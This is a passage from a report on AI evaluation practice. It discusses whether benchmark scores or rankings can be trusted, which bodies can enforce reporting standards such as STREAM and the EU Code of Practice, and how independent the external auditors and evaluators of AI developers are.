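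Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by the original method, the models they tested lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, but their ranking hardly changed. On this view, a benchmark is good for finding the better of two models but is a poor measure of how good either one is. The repairs to Terminal-Bench fit this pattern, raising scores but leaving the ranking almost unchanged.

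His argument holds only when every model faces the same conditions. That isn't the case for language models if some developers have trained on material resembling the test and others have not. Hardt and his colleagues propose training every model on the same such material before testing it, so that no developer gains from having done so privately. This convention is similar in spirit to MLPerf's closed division, but outsiders can apply it only to models they can train.

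Safety decisions require accurate scores, not just accurate rankings. A hospital needs to know how many errors to expect from a model, and whether a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities depends on what it can do, regardless of its rank. Error bars and detailed reports therefore matter more for these decisions than they do on a leaderboard.

### Who can enforce the standards

| Standard | Who can enforce it | What they can do |
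|---|---|---|
| STREAM | nobody | outsiders can grade reports publicly |
| AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 | buyers | demand compliance in contracts |
| AEF-1 | evaluators | turn down work that breaks the terms |
| Every Eval Ever | leaderboards and conferences | reject results without the file |
| MLPerf's rules | MLCommons | reject or remove results |
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission | demand information, test models, fine developers |

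Leaderboards can enforce standards fastest because they control what they publish. Terminal-Bench has removed entries that broke its rules. But a developer that dislikes a leaderboard's rules can leave it and publish its own table of results.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Code of Practice for these models is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a proposal to let the Commission examine models with every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. With that access, officials could check a reported score by running the test themselves.

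American enforcement mostly depends on holding companies to their own statements. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that wrote STREAM into its published safety policy would be legally bound by it. The law also requires large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards, which gives even NIST's voluntary documents some weight. Texas used its deceptive trade practices law in the Pieces Technologies settlement. That kind of law can apply to a figure that is false, or that misleads because nobody defined it, but probably not to a correct figure calculated under a stated rule.

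In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is an agreed standard for the audits.

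An auditor with enough access could confirm that a published score follows its stated rule and that the developer did not leave out worse results. This would address errors, fraud and selective reporting, but it would not settle which rule to use unless the auditors also adopted something like STREAM or a closed division. The pledge is also voluntary.

The auditors' independence also matters. NPR describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies that give them access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is one of the better ones because METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to accept stricter terms, including that payment not depend on the findings and that funding continue after an unflattering report. An auditor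 without these protections has a reason to accept whichever reporting convention the client prefers.
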